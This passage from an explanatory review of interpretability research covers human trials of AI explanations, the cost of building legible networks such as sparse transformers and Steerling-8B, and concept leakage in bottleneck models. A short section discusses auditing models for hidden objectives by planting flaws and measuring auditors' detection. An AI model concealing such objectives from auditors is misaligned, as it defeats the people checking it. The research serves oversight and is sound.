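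Many of the encouraging early results could have come about because explanations made people agree with the system more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight studies in which people used explained advice. In all eight, the system alone did better than people using its advice. In one, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 51.1%, people with the system 74.6% and the system alone 87.0%. When a system is that much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more will improve their scores.

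### When the advice is wrong

In their own trial, Bansal and colleagues chose questions that people and the system answered about equally well, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Some participants worked alone, some saw the system's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. Each group had about 100 people. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the answer.

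On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the system 84%. People who saw the system's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, better than either alone. With the highlights added, they were right 88% of the time, a difference that chance could easily produce. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either.

These flat averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explanations tended to help when the system was right and hurt when it was wrong. But when the system was wrong about a book review, people who saw the highlights did 5% better than those who saw only the system's confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot these mistakes unaided and so learned to rely on the system less.

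The researchers wrote the LSAT explanations themselves, condensing the answers in a preparation book and making up a supporting argument for each wrong choice. The arguments were plausible but had no connection to how the system reached its answers. A fluent chain of thought that ends in a wrong answer might persuade people in the same way, although this trial didn't test that.

Wrong advice also affects clinicians, who have far more training for their decisions than crowd workers do. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) randomized 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians saw descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged two cases without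 AI and six with it. For three of those six, the researchers used a deliberately biased model. About half the clinicians also saw image explanations of the model's predictions.

| Help from the model | Accuracy | Change from working alone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
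| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not reduce the harm from the biased models, but their data are less definite. They estimate that the explanations helped by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the explanations may have made things slightly worse or recovered more than half of the loss. Still, clinicians had a good chance to notice the problem. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

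Neurosurgeons also gained little from explanations in an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with its prediction, then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the map added. The last increase was not statistically significant and may partly come from looking at the scans again.

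Some trials find that explanations improve accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports one such trial, but it included only cases where the system's advice was correct. Anyone who accepted all the advice would have scored perfectly, so the result could reflect either better judgment or greater compliance.

### More to read, fewer corrections

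Explanations might fail because they are unfaithful or hard to understand. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ruled out unfaithfulness by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 crowd workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw its full formula and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions for nearly all the apartments. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, but participants could always see all eight.

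In the first experiment, participants who saw the two-feature formula understood the model better and were much better at guessing what it would predict, by roughly 0.9 standard deviations. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. On average, their adjustments to the model's predictions made the estimates worse.

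The formula also visibly overvalued bathrooms. It added $350,000 for each one, so three bathrooms added $1.05 million to the price of a one-bedroom apartment. People who saw the formula should have found it easier to notice that this price was too high. The table converts the reported test statistics for this apartment into standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that people who saw the formula corrected the price less.

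| Experiment | Shortfall in correction with the formula visible |
|---|---|
| 1: New York prices | 0.19 |
| 2: Prices divided by ten | 0.34 |
| 3: Participants gave their own estimates before meeting the model | 0.01 |
| 4: No warning | 0.37 |
| 4: Warning that the apartment was unusual | 0.00 |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute the shortfall mainly to information overload. People with a formula to read were less likely to notice that the apartment was odd. In the third experiment, participants studied every apartment before they saw the model, and the shortfall disappeared. In the fourth, a red message pointing out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms also removed it. The same message reduced the shortfall only from 0.35 to 0.16 for another, stranger apartment.

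The researchers also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction before giving their own price, and those who could read the formula guessed higher. But the fourth experiment left out that step and the shortfall was just as large, so anchoring on these guesses can't be the whole explanation. The warning helped, but that doesn't prove overload is the cause, because pointing out an oddity would also help people who had stopped looking for one.

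Other evidence also suggests that people struggle with more complicated models. In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) asked 1,000 people to work out what a model would predict, and how the prediction would change if the input changed. Participants did worse as the number of operations in the calculation rose, even though all the models were of types that researchers usually consider interpretable.

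### Trust in the tool and the story

People may also treat an explanation as a sign that a system is competent, without examining its content. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) gives some evidence of this among data scientists, the people one would expect to examine an explanation most carefully. Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 of them a model that used 1994 US census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Some used SHAP and the others used a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input and can therefore show exactly how each one affects the prediction.

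The researchers had planted errors in the data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. This produced a spike in predicted income at 38, and four of the 11 participants identified the problem. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt" were the same category. Ten recognised that a model trained on 1994 data might not work today, but the researchers had asked them about this directly.

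No group worked without a tool, so these counts don't show that the tools made anyone worse. Some participants trusted a tool because it was publicly available and produced charts, but few could accurately describe what the charts showed. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists by Kaur and colleagues, participants leaned towards deploying a model even after recognising suspicious aspects of it, and even when the researchers had deliberately made the explanations nonsensical. More experienced data scientists did this less.

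People's stated trust in a model may not match how they act. In the first apartment experiment, participants who saw the two-feature formula rated their confidence in the model 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than those who saw the eight-feature black box. They didn't follow its predictions any more closely, and the difference in confidence was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

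An explanation can also seem so complete that people stop looking. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a book review that opens with praise and ends with criticism. If the system highlights only the opening, a reader can easily miss the negative ending. In a small pilot, highlighting the evidence for both answers reduced the harm when the system was wrong, but people did worse when it was right. In the main trial, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of highlighting. The researchers also tried highlighting both sides only when the system's confidence was low. People agreed with the system less on those reviews, but their overall accuracy did not improve, perhaps because doubting an answer is easier than finding the right one.

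### The effort of checking

If people accept wrong advice because checking it is too much work, a better explanation should help. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tests this in five studies, in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. The paper argues that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from a correct answer.

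Suppose a correct answer earns 10 cents and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting its advice earns 8 cents on average for no effort. If checking guarantees a correct answer but takes effort that someone would pay 5 cents to avoid, it is worth only 5 cents, so accepting is better. An explanation that reduces the effort to 1 cent makes checking worth 9 cents, and therefore the better choice. Raising the reward to 50 cents also makes checking better, even without an explanation, because accepting is then worth 40 cents and checking 45.

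The maze results fit this account. Explanations reduced overreliance on harder mazes, because solving the maze alone took much more work than checking the explanation. They did not reduce it on easy mazes, in line with most earlier trials. Easier-to-understand explanations and higher pay for accuracy reduced overreliance further. People also put a higher monetary value on explanations when they were easy to follow or the maze was hard.

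Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier trials had null results because their explanations saved people little work. For instance, reading a paragraph that justifies an answer to a comprehension question takes about as much effort as reading the passage. This account is reasonable, and it gives designers something to change. It doesn't explain as easily why a visible formula made people worse at correcting apartment prices, since they could have ignored the formula and looked at the apartment.

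The maze is also an unusually favourable case because anyone can check a proposed route by following it, without knowing how the AI found it. By contrast, an image explanation of a diagnosis may reveal that a model used the wrong part of an X-ray, but it doesn't show the clinician what the patient has.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the explanation, for example by forcing them to wait. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such measures reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct advice. Participants performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for the many evaluations that rely on ratings. Counterfactual explanations, for example, show how an input would have to change for the output to change. The medical imaging review describes a well-designed trial with 118 participants in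 which they scored best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but those ratings don't show whether people made better decisions.

### Harm to people outside the trial

A poor explanation may harm the people affected by a decision as well as those making it. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, argue that it can do more harm than a prediction with no explanation. They describe a judge who rejects a plea agreement even though a model predicted a low risk of reoffending. The explanation listed unstable employment and a criminal record as the factors most important to the prediction, and the judge mistook them for reasons for concern.

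An explanation can lead people to reject good advice. In one example, a credit officer receives 20 SHAP scores, can't interpret them, and ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending. Trials that measure only overreliance would miss this loss.

Several true explanations often fit the same decision, so companies may also choose the one that suits them. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a rejected applicant she would have been approved with a higher income, more time in her job and a smaller loan. The bank does not mention that she would also have been approved if she were a man. Both explanations describe the model correctly, so a test of faithfulness would not detect the deception.

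These cases are illustrations, and Martens and colleagues call for research on how often such harms occur and how serious they are. The trials give mixed support to their claim that explanations can do more damage than the predictions they accompany. In the apartment experiments, showing people the formula made them worse at correcting a large error. In the trial with biased diagnostic models, most of the damage came from the predictions, and the explanations had little effect.

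### How often researchers test explanations on people

Most papers that propose or use explanations probably don't test them with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 mentioned some form of human testing or feedback in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had evaluated an explanation method with people. A news item from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work, gives the number as 126.

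The true share is probably higher. The search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment", but not "user study", a very common name for this kind of research. Nobody read the other 18,001 papers to check for human tests. Suh and colleagues argue that even if the search missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would still be only 7%. But they also cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences in which one in five included an evaluation with users. The samples differ, so 20% can't replace their estimate, but it is a reason to doubt the 0.7% figure.

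Their closer reading, which is firmer evidence, found that 109 (46%) of the 237 relevant papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human testing or feedback did not evaluate their method with people. Many of the others had weak tests. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, some relied on two or three experts, and many only asked participants whether something was explainable or had them compare the new explanation with an obviously worse one.

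### From small decisions to audits

It is unclear how much these trials reveal about experts who inspect large language models. Most of the trials used linear models, saliency maps or highlighted words, and participants made only small decisions. Those in Bansal and colleagues' study took about 17 seconds per review. An auditor may spend weeks on one model, has more reason to get the answer right, and can test an explanation by ablating or patching the parts of the model it mentions. Vasconcelos and colleagues' reasoning implies that higher stakes should reduce overreliance.

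Other differences make an auditor's job harder. Bansal and colleagues told participants after every answer whether it was right, so participants could learn when to distrust the system. An auditor who wrongly concludes that a model has no hidden objective may never find out. Checking also takes a lot of work when the claim concerns a feature or circuit inside the model, because the patching experiments showed that an intervention can succeed through the wrong mechanism.

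The data scientists in *Interpreting Interpretability* are probably the closest comparison, because they were professionals deciding whether a model was ready to use. Explanations of a network's internals may also lead people to see meaning that isn't there, just as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns even for random mixtures of neurons. Some studies have tested internal concepts on people more directly, including one on the concept labels in Steerling-8B, a language model built to be legible.

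A trial closer to a real audit would plant flaws in some models and leave others clean. It would give half the auditors an interpretability tool, and give all of them the same amount of time and the same access to the models. It would then count both the flaws they found and the clean models they wrongly rejected. Without the clean models, a tool that only made auditors more suspicious would appear to work.

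## The performance cost of networks built to be legible

Most of the models explained in the previous section were not designed to be interpretable. Designing a network to be interpretable imposes constraints that can reduce its accuracy or increase the computing power it needs. The size of these effects depends heavily on the kind of data and on how much of the network has to be readable.

### Many models, similar accuracy

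*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, is the best-known argument that a model can be legible without losing accuracy. One of her examples is a rule list, a few lines long, that predicts rearrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that may draw on more than 130 factors.

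Rudin argues that a dataset often allows many models with nearly the same accuracy. For example, whether someone is rearrested depends on many things that court records don't contain, so every model trained on those records soon reaches a similar ceiling on accuracy. If the set of models near that ceiling is large and varied, it probably includes one that people can read. This is a good reason to look for a legible model first, but one may not exist for a given problem, and finding the best short rule list can take a lot of computation.

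Rudin's argument is much harder to apply outside tables. She made it about structured data with meaningful features, such as age or number of offences. The brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, so no short rule about pixels will identify a bird. Lipton had already pointed out that linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match a deep network, and those inputs can be hard to understand even when every weight is visible. A model of a readable type can also be too long to follow, as Slack and colleagues found when people had to work through more operations. The dispute is therefore mainly about images, sound and text, where a network has to build its own features.

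### Decisions that pass through named concepts

For images, a designer can make the network build features that people have named in advance. Koh and colleagues did this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their networks work in two steps:

input → scores for named concepts → answer.

Given an X-ray of a knee, the first step scores concepts such as bone spurs, and the second predicts the severity of arthritis from those scores alone. A doctor who disagrees with a score can change it and see the new prediction. Training requires labels for the concepts as well as for the severity of arthritis.

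On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck network's errors were similar to or slightly smaller than those of an ordinary network. On photographs of 200 bird species, it was less accurate. The ordinary network got about 17.5% of the photographs wrong, while the bottleneck network got about 20% wrong when Koh and colleagues trained both steps together and about 24% wrong when they trained them separately.

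The list of concepts limits what such a model can do. If two species share every attribute on the list, the second step can't tell them apart, however good the first step is. Training the steps together can get round this limit, partly because a concept score may come to carry information that its name doesn't suggest. A more transparent remedy is to add a channel of unnamed concepts for whatever the list leaves out. This restores accuracy but makes part of the model less readable. Language models need this channel even more than bird classifiers do, because nobody can list everything that a text might be about.

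### Setting most of the weights to zero

A more demanding goal is to make the connections themselves readable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly every weight is zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). A neuron with few connections can't easily spread a concept over many other neurons, so the researchers hoped that each neuron would do something they could name.

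The models resemble GPT-2 and learn to predict Python code. After every training step, the training program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually keeps fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Only a quarter of the activations at each point can be nonzero. One component, a table of how strongly each token predicts the next, stays dense. People can easily interpret this table, and because it stores common token pairs, the few remaining weights don't have to.

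Gao and colleagues measured legibility with 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do the job:

1. They attached a switch to every node, meaning a neuron or a single channel through which a layer reads or writes. Switching a node off fixes it at its average activation.
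2. They trained the switches to keep the error on the task low while leaving as few nodes on as possible.
3. They chose the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86%.
4. They counted the connections in that circuit and averaged the counts over the tasks.

A sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code about equally well. The sparse model's circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that record to the end of the string.

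The circuits also pass the reverse test, because removing one while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damages performance on its task. But fixing the nodes outside the circuit at their averages is a lenient test. In a stricter test, any node that is irrelevant according to the explanation may take any value it has on ordinary text. Early results suggested that this test was much harder to pass.

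Circuit size is also only a proxy for how well people understand the model. A second circuit, which tracks how deeply a list is nested inside other lists, has seven nodes and four connections in simplified form. But the six channels it uses have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and parts omitted from the simplified version add another 1,217. The explanation did correctly predict that, because the circuit averages over the model's whole input, it would lose track of nesting in very long lists. Dense models of similar ability make the same mistake.

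### What the zeros cost

How much predictive ability the sparse models lose depends on their width and their number of nonzero weights. At a fixed size, reducing the number of nonzero weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping that number constant makes the circuits smaller and the predictions better, because the same number of connections can be arranged in more ways and each neuron has fewer of them. Training on more text also improves the predictions, but it usually makes the circuits larger.

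Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing power, both to train and to run, than dense models of comparable ability.

A network made mostly of zeros is inefficient to run, even though multiplying by zero requires no work. The chips that run language models are fast because they move and multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. When the nonzero weights are scattered, nearly every block consists mostly of zeros, and the chip processes the zeros anyway. A program can pick out only the nonzero weights, but it then has to use slower parts of the chip. On Nvidia's H100, the block-multiplying units can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Some chips also support a regular pattern with two zeros in every group of four, but this at most doubles the speed.

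During training, the program also has to compute updates for every weight, including those that are zero, because any of them could be among the largest after the next step. The current method leaves many neurons permanently inactive as well. Gao and colleagues think that better software and training methods could avoid much of this waste. They don't think scattered connections can ever be as efficient as dense ones, even on specialised chips, because wiring that can connect any weight to any position takes up space.

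Size is the other obstacle. The researchers had difficulty keeping models legible beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and even the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million weights. They conclude that this method will not produce a legible frontier model. They hope instead to build a series of legible models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The circuits in this series might also occur in larger dense models.

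They also tried to avoid the performance cost by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with translators between the two at every layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. If this worked at scale, auditors could study the readable sparse model while users kept the more efficient dense one. The sparse model would then be a replacement model, and someone would have to show that it computes things the same way as the original.

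### Whether single weights can be read

Circuits for 20 chosen tasks don't show what a model's other connections do. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined connections one at a time. They switched off a single weight and found the places in a large body of text where the model's predictions changed most. They then had a language model describe what those places had in common by writing a small program that marks where the weight should matter.

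Suppose switching a weight off everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. If restoring the weight only at the marked places leaves a rise of 0.002, the description accounts for 80% of the effect. If restoring it only at the unmarked places leaves a rise of 0.009, those places account for 10%. The score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% minus 10%), so this description scores 80% and passes the 75% mark. A description that marks more than half of all positions fails automatically, because it could succeed just by being vague.

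| Model | Weights that pass on the text used to describe them | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

All these percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Between them, sparsity made a weight about six times more likely to have a reliable description. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31%, which is higher than the figures in the last column.

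Sparse models are the most expensive way of making a language model legible, yet most of their surviving weights so far have no reliable description. Many have effects too small for the test to judge properly, and about a quarter of the weights with large effects pass. The test also establishes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes there, which a complete explanation would include.

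### A layer of concepts above an ordinary network

Guide Labs reports a much smaller loss of performance for Steerling-8B, its language model with 8 billion parameters. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) set out to disprove the assumption that interpretability reduces capability. Guide Labs sells this approach, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

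The company first built a system that labels passages of text with more than 33,000 concepts, and ran it on over a trillion tokens. It then trained a *diffusion* language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Between the last layer of this network and its output, the designers placed a *concept module*. The module splits the network's final list of activations, h, into three parts:

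h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

Each concept has a fixed direction, and the module adds these directions together, weighted by how active each concept is. The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of every possible token splits exactly into the same three parts. For example, the word "court" might score 3.0, with 2.0 from named concepts such as legal proceedings, 0.6 from unnamed concepts and 0.4 from the remainder. The concepts would then account for 2.6 of the 3.0, or 87%. The actual average for Steerling-8B is 87.6%, counting named and unnamed concepts together. The design has three times as many unnamed concepts as named ones.

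The module makes up 4% of the model's parameters. If the list of concepts stays the same, the module grows more slowly than the network. It would take up about 89% of the smallest models in the company's tests, which have about 10 million parameters, and under 1% of a frontier model.

#### The fixed offset

To test whether the module makes models worse, Madsen and colleagues trained many small models with and without it, over a thousandfold range of compute. They tested both diffusion models and ordinary models that predict the next token. For each kind, they fitted a curve in which the lowest achievable loss is proportional to compute raised to some power. A more negative power means that the loss falls faster as compute increases.

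For ordinary models, the power was −0.060 without the module and −0.070 with it. For diffusion models, it was −0.053 and −0.072. The company describes these differences as a small, fixed offset and concludes that interpretability doesn't carry a growing penalty. The data support the claim that the penalty didn't grow in the range it tested, and the curves suggest it shrank.

But part of the shrinkage comes from the setup. The smallest models had the same list of concepts as the largest, so the module took up most of their parameters and limited their performance. This makes the later improvement look steeper, as Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. Developers also can't directly infer how much worse a model of a given size will be from an offset in the powers, because it isn't a fixed gap in loss. The fitted curves imply that, with unlimited compute, ordinary models with the module would reach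 a lower loss than those without it (1.19 against 1.86). The margins of error for the two numbers are wide and overlap, so this is weak evidence that the module helps.

The compute figure covers the network and the module but not the work of labelling a trillion tokens, which an ordinary model wouldn't require.

#### Benchmarks

The company also compared the finished model with six open models of similar size, and says each of them used 2 to 16 times more compute. The second column of averages is recalculated from the published scores without GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

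| Model | Average of seven tests | Average without GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.3 |

The six models average 57.8, which puts Steerling-8B about 11% behind, close to the company's claim of roughly 10%. Two weak models, Llama 2 and DeepSeek, lower that average, and Steerling-8B is 17% behind the other four. It leads Llama 2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K, where it scores 44.4% and they score 13.1% and 17.4%. Guide Labs had added mathematical text late in training because the model was weak in mathematics. The other models' scores come from their developers' reports, so the test conditions may differ.

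These results don't isolate the effect of the concept module. Steerling-8B had less compute than its rivals, and its training went wrong for reasons that had little to do with concepts. Late in the main run, the training program was hiding too much of each text, and the model lost about a quarter of its best score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. A shorter second stage corrected this and raised the MMLU score by 17 points. An error that large could hide a substantial loss of performance caused by the module, or look like one. A fair test would compare Steerling-8B with a second 8-billion-parameter model trained the same way on the same data but without the module, and the benchmark comparison doesn't include such a model. Since all the results come from the seller, the most useful independent test would be to train both models.

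The company tried removing the remainder from a smaller model, so that every prediction had to pass entirely through concepts. That model became so much less capable that the company kept the remainder in Steerling-8B.

Using the concepts to steer the model also lowered the quality of its text. Before the second training stage, steered text scored 0.97 out of 2 for quality, compared with 1.59 when the researchers described the concept in the prompt instead. The company then trained the model to respond to steering. In a trial run, this changed each of five benchmark scores by less than 2 points, and the quality of steered text improved.

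### Why the two results are compatible

OpenAI's models need at least 100 times more compute, while Guide Labs reports a penalty that barely grows. These results don't conflict, because the two teams made different parts of the network readable. At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues constrained nearly every connection. Guide Labs constrained the last step before the output, and about 96% of the parameters in its model, Steerling-8B, belong to an ordinary network. A user of Steerling-8B can see that the concept of legal proceedings raised the score of "court", but not how the earlier layers identified legal proceedings as the topic. In OpenAI's sparse model, a user can trace a quotation mark from the input to the answer.

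The rest of the field loosely fits this pattern. Barez and colleagues describe training methods that limit each attention head to a few particular earlier tokens, while the model performs about as well as before. This makes the attention patterns readable but does not change the other layers. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks go much further, replacing each weight with a curve that people can plot and sometimes recognise as a formula. They take more compute to train than standard networks, and nobody has convincingly shown that they work at the size of a large language model.

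A small loss in performance can also mean that the network has bypassed the constraint. An earlier design used a function that let a few strongly active neurons suppress the others. More neurons ended up with a single clear meaning, but the suppressed neurons still carried mixtures of features at low strength, and a later step in the network amplified them again. With limited attention, the lost connections seem to have been mostly redundant. Performance holds up in both cases, so to tell them apart, someone also has to check whether the network still uses what the constraint was meant to remove.

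### What a sparse autoencoder leaves out

Training a sparse autoencoder leaves the original model unchanged, so the model itself performs as well as before. However, its predictions get worse if it continues from the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of its own activations. The increase in loss measures how much useful information the autoencoder's features leave out.

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), another OpenAI team led by Leo Gao trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4. When its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. That is a large drop in performance from changing a single layer, though autoencoders have improved since. Newer studies often report how much of the variation in the activations an autoencoder recovers, such as the 85%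 that Korznikov and colleagues measured at one layer of Gemma 2 2B. This percentage can't be converted directly into lost performance, because the missing 15% may include details that strongly affect the output.

Another common measure can make the loss look trivial. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 10 if someone replaces a layer's activations with zeros and to 2.2 if the model uses the reconstruction. The autoencoder has then recovered 7.8 of the 8 units at stake, or 97.5%. But a loss of 2.2 is 10% higher than the original. With the power of −0.060 that Madsen and colleagues found for ordinary models, the equivalent reduction in training compute is a factor of

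(2.2 / 2.0)^(1 / 0.060) ≈ 4.9.

An autoencoder that recovers 97.5% of the loss could reduce a model's performance to that of one trained with a fifth of the compute. This estimate is rough because it assumes a simple power law between loss and compute, which doesn't hold over every range, but it shows how a model can become much less capable even when the percentage recovered is high.

Users don't experience this loss as long as researchers use the autoencoder only for study, but the resulting explanation describes a somewhat weaker model than the one people are using. It may therefore omit whatever separates the two models, including the abilities that required the most training. The problem gets worse when researchers replace many layers at once, as Ameisen and colleagues did with the replacement model that agreed with the original on half of the test prompts.

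### Frontier models

We can't estimate from these results how much performance a frontier model would lose if it were built to be legible. The sparse models are thousands of times smaller than current systems, and Gao and colleagues say that more capable models might solve hard problems in ways that have no simple description. If so, more efficient chips wouldn't help, because even a sparse network's circuits would be too large for people to follow.

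Steerling-8B is closer in size, and its designers made a useful forecast of its loss from small models. They predicted 2.61, and the finished model reached 2.72, which is slightly worse. Forecasts of its legibility were less consistent. For one measure, the overlap between named and unnamed concepts (lower is better), a forecast based on compute alone gave 2.16, and one based on the number of parameters and tokens gave 0.62. The actual value was 1.55. Since two reasonable methods disagreed this much at 8 billion parameters, neither is a safe guide to a much larger model.

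The prediction that the concept module would take up under 1% of a frontier model also assumes that the list of concepts doesn't grow. A model that has learned more mathematics or biology than Steerling-8B will probably use concepts that aren't among the 33,000 on the list. The designers would have to either lengthen the list, which adds parameters and labelling work, or let the unnamed concepts and the remainder account for more of each prediction.

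The benchmarks are another weak point because they consist of short questions and brief completions, while developers increasingly use frontier models for long tasks. Small deficits can add up over many steps. If a single error ruins a 100-step task, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the task 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 98.5% of the time completes it 22% of the time. A legible model that looks almost as good on short questions could therefore be much less useful for long tasks, unless it can notice and correct its mistakes.

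## What changes when legibility is part of the training goal

Training changes a network's weights in whatever way improves its score. If part of the score measures how legible the network looks, training can improve that part without making the network easier to understand. Researchers have studied this most closely in concept bottleneck models, which base every decision on scores for named concepts.

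### Concept scores that carry extra information

Suppose a bottleneck model has to tell zebras from tigers, and its only concept is "striped". Both animals are striped, so the concept can't help. But the score is a number between 0 and 1, and training may settle on 0.97 for zebras and 0.91 for tigers. A person reads both as "yes". The final step of the model can then compute

100 × (score − 0.94),

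which is 3 for a zebra and −3 for a tiger. The usual conversion into probabilities makes the model 95% sure of "zebra" in the first case and 95% sure of "tiger" in the second. Information about the species has leaked into the decimals of the "striped" score, and researchers call this *concept leakage*.

Training both steps together rewards leakage. Lowering the tiger's score from 0.97 to 0.91 raises the standard penalty for a wrong concept score by about 0.06, but it cuts the penalty for misjudging the species from 0.69, the value for a coin flip, to 0.05. The tiger's total penalty therefore falls unless the designers weight the concept penalty about ten times as heavily as the species penalty.

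Leakage can also make a correct intervention harmful. If a user confirms that the tiger is striped by setting its score to 1, the final step gives 6, and the model assigns a probability of more than 99% to the animal being a zebra. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical version, in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, so training may store signs of spread in the score for grade. A clinician who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

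In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues found strong evidence of leakage on the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. They trained models with only one of the ten medical concepts at a time and compared the models' predictions with predictions made from that concept's true value.

| Model | Error with one concept (range over ten) | Error with all ten |
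|---|---|---|
| Both steps trained together | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Steps trained separately | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Prediction from true concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a single concept score did nearly as well as all ten scores together, and better than the true value of any single concept, so it must have carried information beyond its own concept.

Leakage can also occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every four and five from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a network to score each image for "is a 4" and "is a 5". They froze this network and trained a second one to use the two scores to predict whether the digit was odd or even. It was right 69% of the time, although the true answer to both concepts was always no, which allows only 50%. A score depends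 on how far an image lies from the concept's boundary, so two images that are both clearly not fours can get slightly different scores, and the second network can use the difference. Meaningless concepts, defined by random boundaries, leaked in the same way.

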